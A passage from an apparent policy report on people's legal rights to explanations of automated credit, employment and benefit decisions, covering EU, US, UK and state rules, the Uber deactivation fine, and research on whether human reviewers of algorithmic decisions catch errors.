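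CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it didn't have to tell her any more. It had already told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court found that this wasn't enough for CK to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

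The decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, thought the company had already done enough, even though it had told CK nothing more. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
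- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data got the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether its account was true. She had good reason to check, because the information the company had sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal was that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how much CK was entitled to know.

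### Why an algorithm isn't an explanation

CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this is a genuine right to an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, in a way that let her understand which data it had used. The right is mainly meant to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

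Handing over an algorithm doesn't meet this standard. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK the expert's four items and nothing else, it would probably still have broken the law. But a company still owes an explanation, however complicated the calculation is.

The word "actually" in the Court's standard means that an explanation needs some faithfulness as well as clarity. The savings letter is concise and easy to understand, but it doesn't describe what the bank did, because the case worker found the reason only after letting the refusal stand. The standard also means that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the assessment it showed CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

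The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find the score sufficiently explained if CK was told to what extent changes in the personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court didn't require one or say one would always be enough. A counterfactual also might not alert the man whose file contained a namesake's missed payments to the error. He could discover it by asking for a copy of his data, which is a separate part of the same right.

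It is less clear how anyone can tell whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court worried that companies could give people false information if nobody could verify it. The Court of Justice didn't say that CK must receive enough information to test the explanation herself, so she may have to rely on a regulator or a court with access to the company's records.

### Who decides what is secret

Under EU law, a trade secret is information that isn't generally known, that is commercially valuable because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A credit-scoring formula can easily meet this definition. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data whenever that access would reveal a business or trade secret.

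The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like this. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person gets to see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. CK had to go to court repeatedly to get this far, which few people would do over a €10 contract. More than five years passed between the first court's decision in her favour and the EU ruling, after which the case went back to Vienna.

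Explanations and trade secrets may conflict less than companies suggest. The invented bank could tell its applicant, "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan", without revealing its points table. A competitor would need a great many such letters to reconstruct the table. Górski reports that European courts had already taken a similar approach in earlier cases, letting companies withhold source code and exact parameters but not the main factors or the kinds of data used. US courts accepted that the formula behind the COMPAS reoffending score could stay secret where the decision had a separate rationale.

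### Three European rights

CK's case concerned one of three explanation rights in EU law. They differ in what triggers them and in who has to explain.

| Right | When it applies | Who must explain | What the person can get | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation responsible for the data processing | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | May 2018 |
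| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | A clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, which the person thinks harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | A clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably later in practice |

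The GDPR right covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. The invented bank could argue that its decision wasn't, because a case worker looked at the score. An earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA weakens this argument, because it treats a score as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. For the same reason, a scoring company like Dun & Bradstreet may have to provide an explanation when someone else refuses a contract.

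For loans, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) avoids most of this dispute. The bank must explain any assessment that involves automated processing, even if the case worker considered the application carefully. A bank that buys its scores can't send the applicant to the scoring company instead. Lenders must also document the information they used, which some of the Finnish lenders that FIN-FSA reviewed had failed to keep for the life of the loan. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), member states must apply the rules from 20 November 2026, so lenders and courts have had about two weeks' experience with them.

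The directive also creates a right to "human intervention", which consists of an explanation from the lender, a chance to express a point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. Read literally, this suggests that a person has to be involved in giving the explanation, since an automated letter would not normally be called human intervention. A lender might argue that a person only needs to be available for questions.

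However, the applicant has to ask for the explanation. When a lender refuses her, it must tell her without delay. It must also tell her whether the assessment was based on automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. It doesn't have to give its reasons in this first notice.

Article 86 is aimed at a wider range of decisions. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) list recruitment, school admissions, public benefits, credit scoring, and health and life insurance among the areas the article covers. They think it applies, in principle, to any use of AI that could substantially influence a decision, even if a human makes the decision. They also argue that a deployer can't avoid the duty to explain by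 claiming that it used a high-risk system only for a minor task, because the organisation that owes the explanation could then decide whether the right to one exists.

For credit, though, Article 86 may add little. It applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it. Because of the phrase "to the extent", Article 86 may still apply to points the directive doesn't cover, such as how the AI fits into the bank's wider procedure. Article 86 matters more for jobs and benefits, which have no equivalent of the credit directive.

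### Whether the EU postponed Article 86

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and delayed many of its rules, but it didn't formally postpone Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start of the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems like these, found in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the original date. The European Commission's *Article 86*, current as of 27 July 2026, shows no changes to the official text.

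Even so, probably hardly anyone can rely on the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The right applies only to high-risk AI systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. The amendment also contains a grace period. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. An employer could cite both provisions if a job applicant asked for an explanation today.

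A court could interpret the grace period more narrowly. In explaining it, the amendment's introductory text mainly discusses providers, who would otherwise need to redesign or certify their products, and a deployer can explain a decision without doing either. But the grace period itself covers "operators" with no exception for explanations, so the employer seems to have the better argument.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The man whose food support was refused after a language model read his file could therefore wait several years for this right. The GDPR already covers the payroll applicant whose dates were misread, because her rejection was automatic.

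The GDPR could change too, because the rest of the EU's simplification package, which is still under negotiation, includes proposed amendments to it. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, usd AG expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

US lenders have the same duty to give reasons for refusing credit whether or not they use a computer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rules that implement it, a lender generally has to notify a refused applicant within 30 days and either give the reasons or tell her that she can request them. The reasons must be specific and include the main ones. It isn't enough to tell an applicant that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards or score high enough.

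The official commentary on Regulation B already addressed several problems that now come up with AI. The reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually scored, and it can't leave out a main reason even if the applicant might not see how it relates to creditworthiness. If a lender uses both a score and human judgement, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. The savings letter would probably break this rule, because the applicant failed on a score that didn't include savings.

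American notices can still be very short. A lender can write "length of employment" without saying that one year was too short, and it doesn't have to say what would have changed the result. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but people in the survey experiments on loan explanations generally preferred six factors to three.

The commentary also lets a lender choose its reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The choice of comparison can change which factor appears most important, as the Shapley example showed. The lender doesn't have to tell the applicant which comparison it used.

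India has a similar duty to give reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a Reserve Bank of India code that requires lenders to give the main reasons for a rejection in writing. The paper raises the question of what a bank should write if its model consists of several hundred decision trees. The bank could name the factor that an approximation ranked highest, describe a change that would have reversed the decision, or send a sentence that a loan officer wrote afterwards. A duty to give "the main reasons" doesn't settle which of these is acceptable, but a rule like the American one would at least exclude an officer's sentence unrelated to the score.

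### Colorado and California

State laws extend the duty to explain beyond credit, but the most recent ones are weaker than their supporters hoped. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) gave the same date in July.

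After an adverse decision, the organisation will have 30 days to explain it, according to Dupree, in *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* lists what the person must receive:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the role the tool played
- a simple way to request more information about the tool and the data it used
- an explanation of the right to correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review

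Dupree adds that organisations have to offer human review only where it is commercially reasonable. A bank that handles thousands of small loans might argue that it isn't.

The 2024 law would have required organisations to state the reasons for an adverse decision. Brightmine's summary of the new law refers instead to a description of the decision, which could be a weaker requirement. For example, "We refused your application, and our scoring tool materially influenced the result" describes a decision without giving a reason for it. The state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January, according to Particle News' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure*, and these could require more detail.

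California's privacy regulator finished its rules in September 2025 and gave businesses already using automated tools for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. People will be able to ask how a tool processed their personal information, what it produced about them and how the business used the result. The rules cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, so a case worker who simply accepts the score wouldn't qualify.

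Two exceptions narrow the California right. A business doesn't have to disclose trade secrets when it explains its tool, whereas a European company has to submit a disputed secret to a regulator or court. California's privacy law also exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of what a bank holds about a loan applicant. The rules may therefore help someone rejected for a job more than someone refused a loan.

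### Two letters to the same applicant

The invented bank could send the woman who scored 49 either of the following letters. Both are written for this example.

The vague letter:

> Thank you for your loan application. We assessed it against our lending criteria and cannot offer you credit. We use an automated scoring system that considers factors such as income, employment and payment history. You have the right to a human assessment. You can contest this decision by calling us.

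The specific letter:

> We have refused your loan application. Our automated scoring system gave you 49 points, and we lend at 55 or more. It used your yearly income of €30,000, your one year in your current job, and a payment to your phone company that our records show as missed in March. The missed payment took 8 points off your score. Without it, you would have had 57. You would also have reached 55 with four years in your job or an income of €42,000. A case worker looked at the score and did not change it. If our record of the missed payment is wrong, or if there is something we should know about it, you can call us. A member of staff will explain the decision, listen to you and review it.

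The vague letter might be lawful in the EU as a first notice of refusal, because it mentions the automated scoring, the right to a human assessment and a way to contest the decision. If the applicant then asked for an explanation and got the same text again, the bank would almost certainly fail the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard. The text, which the bank could send to every applicant it turned down, would tell her what kinds of data the bank considers, but not what it had recorded about her or why it refused her.

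The specific letter is much better because it shows her which of her data the bank used, how the bank reached the result and what would have changed it. She can also tell what to dispute. If the phone company made a mistake, she can prove it, and if she missed the payment because she was in hospital, she can ask for an exception. The bank would have to make sure that whoever answers the phone has the authority to grant one.

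The specific letter still doesn't mention the risks of the automated processing, which the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain. The bank could add, "The system relies on payment records from other companies and can't check whether they are correct." That would be useful to her, since a wrong record may have led to the decision.

If the bank wanted to protect its points table, it could leave out the points and still tell her almost everything useful. She would learn nearly as much from "You would have qualified without the missed payment" as from the difference between 49 and 57. The bank couldn't reasonably leave out the missed payment, which is her own data.

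In the US, the vague letter would not meet the legal requirement if the bank sent it as its statement of reasons. A list reading "delinquent credit obligations, length of employment, income" could be enough, if those were the bank's main reasons. The applicant would learn about the missed payment from that list, but not that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed it.

### Whether technical explanations are a fiction

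Górski argues that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which an organisation formally complies with the law but the person affected learns nothing useful. When researchers showed the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP to the kinds of people who might receive it, those people were unsure how to interpret it. Lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument, but were given passages of text with some words highlighted. Those in tax law found the explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with. Such explanations generally need instructions on how to read them.

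The directive requires lenders to explain the "logic" of the processing and its "significance and effects", which Górski points out could mean anything from a note that the bank used AI to the full set of formulas. Organisations may give the least explanation that the law and their software allow. Górski also cites research suggesting that banks value readable models mainly because they are easier for staff to improve, rather than because they help customers.

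The guidance that Europe's data protection authorities endorse is one model for the justification Górski wants instead. Under this guidance, organisations should explain what data they use, why those data are relevant, how they build a profile of someone, why the profile matters, and how they use it to decide.

Other researchers also find that lawyers and engineers mean different things by an explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal scholars expect from technical explanations, describes an earlier project whose 13 categories of explanation covered more than engineers usually mean by the word. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) accepts that legal explanations may cover more than causes.

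The best reply is that Górski's criticism applies mostly to documents that EU law already rejects. Since *Dun & Bradstreet*, a bank that sends a borrower only a page of weights is not even formally complying with the law. Górski cites rulings from Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the general weights for all cases, but the Court of Justice has since ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the result in their own case.

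Technical methods can also help a bank write a good letter, even if customers never see their output. To say that the applicant would have scored 57 without the missed payment, the bank has to run the calculation again. Anyone could do that by hand with a points table, but with a complex model nobody could write the sentence truthfully without software. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods* shows how lawyers and engineers could work on this together. Its legal expert translated the AI Act's requirements into properties such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and marked each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified. The researchers then ranked explanation methods by how well they fitted. A bank can use such a ranking to rule out methods that would make its letter false, though the ranking doesn't measure whether a borrower will understand the letter.

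A justification without a technical explanation could be made up, as the savings letter was. The Court's requirement to describe what the bank "actually applied" guards against this better than requiring a well-argued justification would.

The specific letter tells the applicant that a missed payment took 8 points off her score but, as Górski rightly points out, not why the bank thinks one missed payment should matter that much. She can dispute whether she missed the payment, but she has little basis for disputing the size of the deduction. The bank could add how often borrowers with one missed payment have failed to repay, if it has the figures. If it has no such figures, a regulator would probably want to know why it deducts 8 points.

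## Whether the human in the process can explain

In its specific letter, the bank promises that a member of staff will explain the refusal, listen to the applicant and review the decision. Whether the employee who answers the phone can keep that promise depends mostly on what the bank has given them.

| What the employee needs | In the applicant's case | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The case file and the model's output | Her application, the payment record and the score of 49 | They can only repeat that the bank said no |
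| Knowledge of what the system considers | The points table, and the fact that it ignores the reason for a missed payment | They may guess at a reason, such as her lack of savings |
| Time | Long enough to read the file and ring the phone company | They accept the payment record as it stands |
| Authority to change the result | Permission to correct the record or overlook the missed payment | They may agree that the refusal was wrong but can't reverse it |
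| A record of what the bank weighed | A note of what the first case worker read and why they let the score stand | They can explain the score but not the decision |

If the applicant convinced an employee that the payment record was wrong, but the employee lacked the authority to change the result, the applicant would have to start again with somebody else. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, written for London's borough councils, combines these tasks in its principle that there must always be a human who can control the process, explain why specific things happened and respond directly to residents.

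The record is easy to neglect because nobody needs it until someone complains. The employee who answers the phone may not be the case worker who accepted the score, and that case worker may not remember the refusal after handling hundreds of others. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also points out that poor traceability makes errors harder to find and correct.

Time is probably the hardest thing to provide. If the model recommends 600 refusals a week and the bank has one case worker who works 35 hours, she has three and a half minutes for each refusal, which isn't enough to ring a phone company. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that human review can't keep up with automated decisions. If an organisation had enough staff to review every decision carefully enough to justify it as their own, those staff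 could have made the decisions themselves.

This is a good argument against reviewing everything, but the bank could review only the refusals that people dispute. If 30 of the 600 applicants dispute their refusals, the case worker has 70 minutes for each. The drawback is that nobody will have considered any of the refusals before the bank sent them.

### When the law counts a decision as automated

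Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that one example in the regulation's introductory text is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Europe's data protection authorities interpret the article as a ban in their guidelines, so it protects the applicant even if she doesn't object.

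The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The invented bank might argue that it couldn't offer small loans without automatic refusals, but it would still need the employee on the phone.

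The case worker looked at the score, but that probably isn't enough to take the refusal outside Article 22. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". According to a passage quoted by Zwenne (2022), a decision isn't solely automated if a person reviews the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account. The case worker who accepted the score of 49 doesn't seem to have considered any other factors. If they had read the whole application and thought about the applicant's short time in her job, the decision would probably have fallen outside Article 22, even if they had still refused her.

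This gives organisations an incentive to involve a person just enough to avoid the GDPR right to an explanation. A rejected job applicant could lose that right because a recruiter considered her file, even if the recruiter kept no note of what they thought about it. In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for processes that include humans basically as rubber stamps. The decision is recorded as a human one, but the human may have no reasons of their own to give.

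The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21) makes this harder for lenders. Under the ruling, a score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, a refused borrower might get no explanation from either company. The bank could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency could say that it had only supplied a number and hadn't refused anybody.

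Not every score counts as a decision under the ruling, because a lender that treats the score as one consideration among several may not draw strongly on it, even if the score is part of every file. Whether Article 22 applies to the agency therefore depends partly on how the lender's case workers use the score, which neither the applicant nor the agency can easily see.

According to Rijo, the UK loosened its version of the rule in February 2026 and now allows significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with an exception for sensitive data such as health records. A decision still counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance on recruitment from the UK's data protection regulator, says the involvement must be active and not a "rubber stamp".

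### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the ban in Article 22 and for not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system automatically suspended a driver's account when it flagged possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers couldn't earn money through Uber without an active account.

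*Automated decisions* (2026), by France's data protection authority, CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". CNIL worked with the Dutch authority on the case.

Uber disputes this account. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the company said its policies include human reviews and let drivers challenge suspensions. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a human always reviewed these cases before a permanent deactivation, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It considered the fine disproportionate partly because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

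The two accounts of the fraud cases could both be true, because the authority objected to the temporary suspensions and Uber's defence is about the permanent ones. Their accounts of the low-rating cases contradict each other. Uber has appealed, and the courts have not yet made a final decision. The Dutch authority says Uber has stopped the violations.

The fraud cases show why the timing of human involvement matters. Uber's system could suspend drivers for suspected fraud, either taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Both depend on the driver's intent. A driver might have taken a detour because the police had closed a road, which a person could find out by asking. An employee who reviewed the suspension a few days later might restore the account, but the driver would already have lost several days' income. That employee could explain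 what had triggered the suspension, but if the authority is right, no one had judged beforehand whether it was enough to stop someone from working.

Drivers also waited a long time for an answer. More than 170 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, and the French authority received their complaint in 2020.

Some decisions may be too frequent for a person to consider each one. In a collective claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation alleges that Uber also breaks Article 22 when it uses software to set drivers' pay for each trip and choose who is offered it. If a court agrees, Uber could hardly have an employee consider every trip. It would need one of the article's exceptions, or rules for pay and allocation that people had set and could explain.

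The rule may change before these cases end. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal from November 2025 to turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation could automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

### Why a person's presence isn't enough

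The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered human review in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), for which it held ten sessions of oral evidence and received more than 70 written submissions. The committee said in its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not sufficient" for meaningful human involvement.

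In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) summarises the committee's reasoning that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form a view that the system's output hasn't simply shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. The case worker who saw the score of 49 before opening the applicant's file might fail the committee's test even with plenty of time and full authority, because the score could influence how they read the file.

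Even a well-meaning reviewer may have little to tell people. The committee found that AI systems are often opaque, and an HR officer can't explain an instruction that a supplier has kept secret. The committee also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. It therefore wants legal duties for developers as well as deployers.

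It also wants organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, quotes its call for "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". Like the disclosure that most Americans wanted, such an explanation might not include the reasons for an individual refusal. The campaign group Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

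Some researchers doubt that better rules for reviewers would be enough. Crick describes a 2022 review by Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that these policies often expect people to do things they can't do reliably, according to the evidence, and may give false reassurance about flawed systems. CNIL's *Human supervision and decision-support* (2024) similarly warns that human intervention can make a system's results worse, because some people accept its suggestions blindly (*automation bias*) and others rigidly reject them.

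One experiment suggests that oversight can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes participants who could delegate an estimation task to an algorithm or to an equally accurate human. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust the recommendation. Being allowed to adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their estimates, but their adjustments reduced accuracy. They were also less likely to adjust the algorithm's recommendations than the human's, although the two sets of recommendations were almost identical.

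Despite this result, bank staff may sometimes be right to overrule the model. A case worker who has just learned from the phone company that it recorded the payment wrongly has a much better reason to change a result than someone adjusting an estimate on a hunch. But the experiment is a reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the review works.

### Whether reviewers look at the reasons

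Reviewers can't give people reasons they have chosen not to see. The loan experiments that Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute summarised, from Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested whether people would choose to see an AI's reasons. Participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to make decisions about real $10,000 loans from a private US lender.

The registered plan, Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, was to recruit 2,500 people through the website Prolific and show each of them two borrowers. They could approve both loans or only one. Half of the participants would earn a bonus that depended on repayment, while the other half had no financial stake in it. Most could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's prediction, though some would always see one and others never would. There were three versions:

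- a vague description of how the AI, a neural network, predicts risk
- the same description with a SHAP explanation of the borrower's finances
- the same description with a SHAP explanation that also covered race and gender

When the explanation revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to ask for the prediction and avoid the explanation. Chan thinks this is consistent with wilful ignorance.

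The avoidance faded without the demographic details, which Chan planned to replace with odd or even phone numbers for some participants. It also faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial. This makes it unlikely that people were simply avoiding the effort of reading, since a financial explanation takes effort to read too.

The participants weren't professional loan officers, who might worry more about breaking discrimination law. Still, many lenders have a similar conflict of interest, because they want borrowers to repay and may not want to know exactly how the model identifies those who will. If the invented bank let its case workers choose whether to open an explanation, and tied their bonuses to repayment, the employees with the most influence over refusals might know the least about the reasons for them. The bank could avoid this by showing every case worker the explanation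 and basing bonuses on something other than repayment.

### Whether seeing the reasons helps

Showing people an AI's reasons doesn't guarantee that they will notice its mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers, and paid them for accuracy. An AI recommended an answer for each biography, and its mistakes followed gender stereotypes, such as labelling a male teacher a professor.

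The researchers built two models that gave the same recommendations but relied on different words. Some participants saw an explanation that highlighted gendered words, others saw one that highlighted words relevant to the job, and a third group saw none. Because the recommendations were identical, any difference in participants' decisions came from the explanations.

Neither explanation made participants more accurate, or better at overriding wrong recommendations while keeping correct ones, but both changed which recommendations they followed. Participants who saw gendered words overrode the AI more often to go against the stereotype, for example by classifying a woman as a professor whether or not she was one. Those who saw job-related words went along with the stereotype more, and classified more men as professors even when the men were teachers.

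The gendered explanations reduced the gap between men's and women's error rates, and the job-related ones increased it. The gendered explanations had only led people to make different mistakes, but a regulator who looked only at that gap might conclude that they had helped people find the AI's mistakes.

This is a problem for the invented bank because income, time in the job and missed payments all look relevant to a loan. A case worker who sees these factors listed may accept the refusal more readily, even if the record of missed payments is wrong.

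An explanation can raise accuracy while making reviewers catch fewer mistakes. Suppose a model is right about 80 of every 100 applicants, and a case worker overrides it for 20 of them at random. On average, the case worker will reverse 16 correct recommendations and fix 4 mistakes, which leaves 68 correct decisions. Now suppose explanations make the case worker trust the model more, so they override it for only 10 applicants, still at random. They will reverse 8 correct recommendations and fix 2 mistakes on average, which leaves 74 correct decisions. Accuracy would rise by 6 percentage points, but an applicant the model got wrong would be half as likely to have the mistake fixed.

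Schoeffer and colleagues likewise argue that explanations in earlier research may seem to help only because people follow an accurate AI more often. They cite a 2022 review which implies that, in most studies, explanations did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's decisions. An exception is a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, in which explanations greatly improved people's ability to detect deception.

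Chan found a more recent exception in the experiment where participants were willing to pay too little for explanations. Participants guessed whether a real past borrower had repaid a loan, and some received private information about the borrower. Explanations complemented this information and made decisions more accurate.

This may suggest when explanations help a reviewer. A reviewer who has only the information the model used can judge whether its reasons sound sensible, but usually needs to know more to tell when a reason is wrong in a particular case. The loan applicant knows that she paid her phone bill. If she tells the case worker, who can see that the missed payment took 8 points off her score, the case worker will realize that the refusal depends on a mistake. If this is right, reviewers should talk to the affected person before they reach a decision, not only when they explain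 it.

### What override rates show

An organisation may want to prove that its reviewers do more than approve the system's recommendations. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority argued in draft guidance from 2025 that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. An obvious measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change.

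An override rate of zero across thousands of cases would be hard to reconcile with independent review, unless the system was almost perfect. Any other rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many recommendations were wrong. If two banks each reviewed 1,000 refusals and reversed 20, for example, their identical rates wouldn't show whether they had reviewed the refusals equally well.

| | Wrong refusals | Wrong refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Override rate |
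|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 25 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Second bank | 100 | 2 | 18 | 2% |

Reviewers at the first bank found most of the mistakes. Those at the second did no better than if they had picked 20 files at random, and they left 98 people wrongly refused. Overruling the system more often wouldn't necessarily be better, because reviewers can do so out of prejudice or a general dislike of computers.

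Evidence from courts shows that people do depart from a system's advice. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research in which decision aids affected incarceration much less than expected, which the researchers attributed to judges following the aids to very different degrees. But this variation isn't evidence of good judgement, and a defendant's treatment may have depended on which judge heard the case.

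Reversals after a complaint are even harder to interpret. Suppose the invented bank reverses 12 of the 30 refusals that people dispute, or 40%. That rate can't be applied to all 600 refusals, because people with a mistake in their file are probably more likely to complain. Some of the other 570 refusals may also have been wrong, since many of those applicants may not have known that they could ask for a review. PPC Land reports a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know that they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

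A bank could learn more by slipping its reviewers files with deliberate errors, such as a payment record that belongs to someone else, and counting how many errors they catch. The reviewers might be more careful, though, if they knew about the test.

If case workers recorded their reasons and a provisional decision before seeing the score, the bank could also count how often the score changed their minds. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 200 cases where the case workers had provisionally approved the loan, and they switch to refusal in 180 of them. That 90% rate would be good evidence that the bank draws strongly on the score. To explain the decision truthfully to any of those 180 applicants, an employee would have to say that a case worker had been ready to approve the loan until they saw the score.
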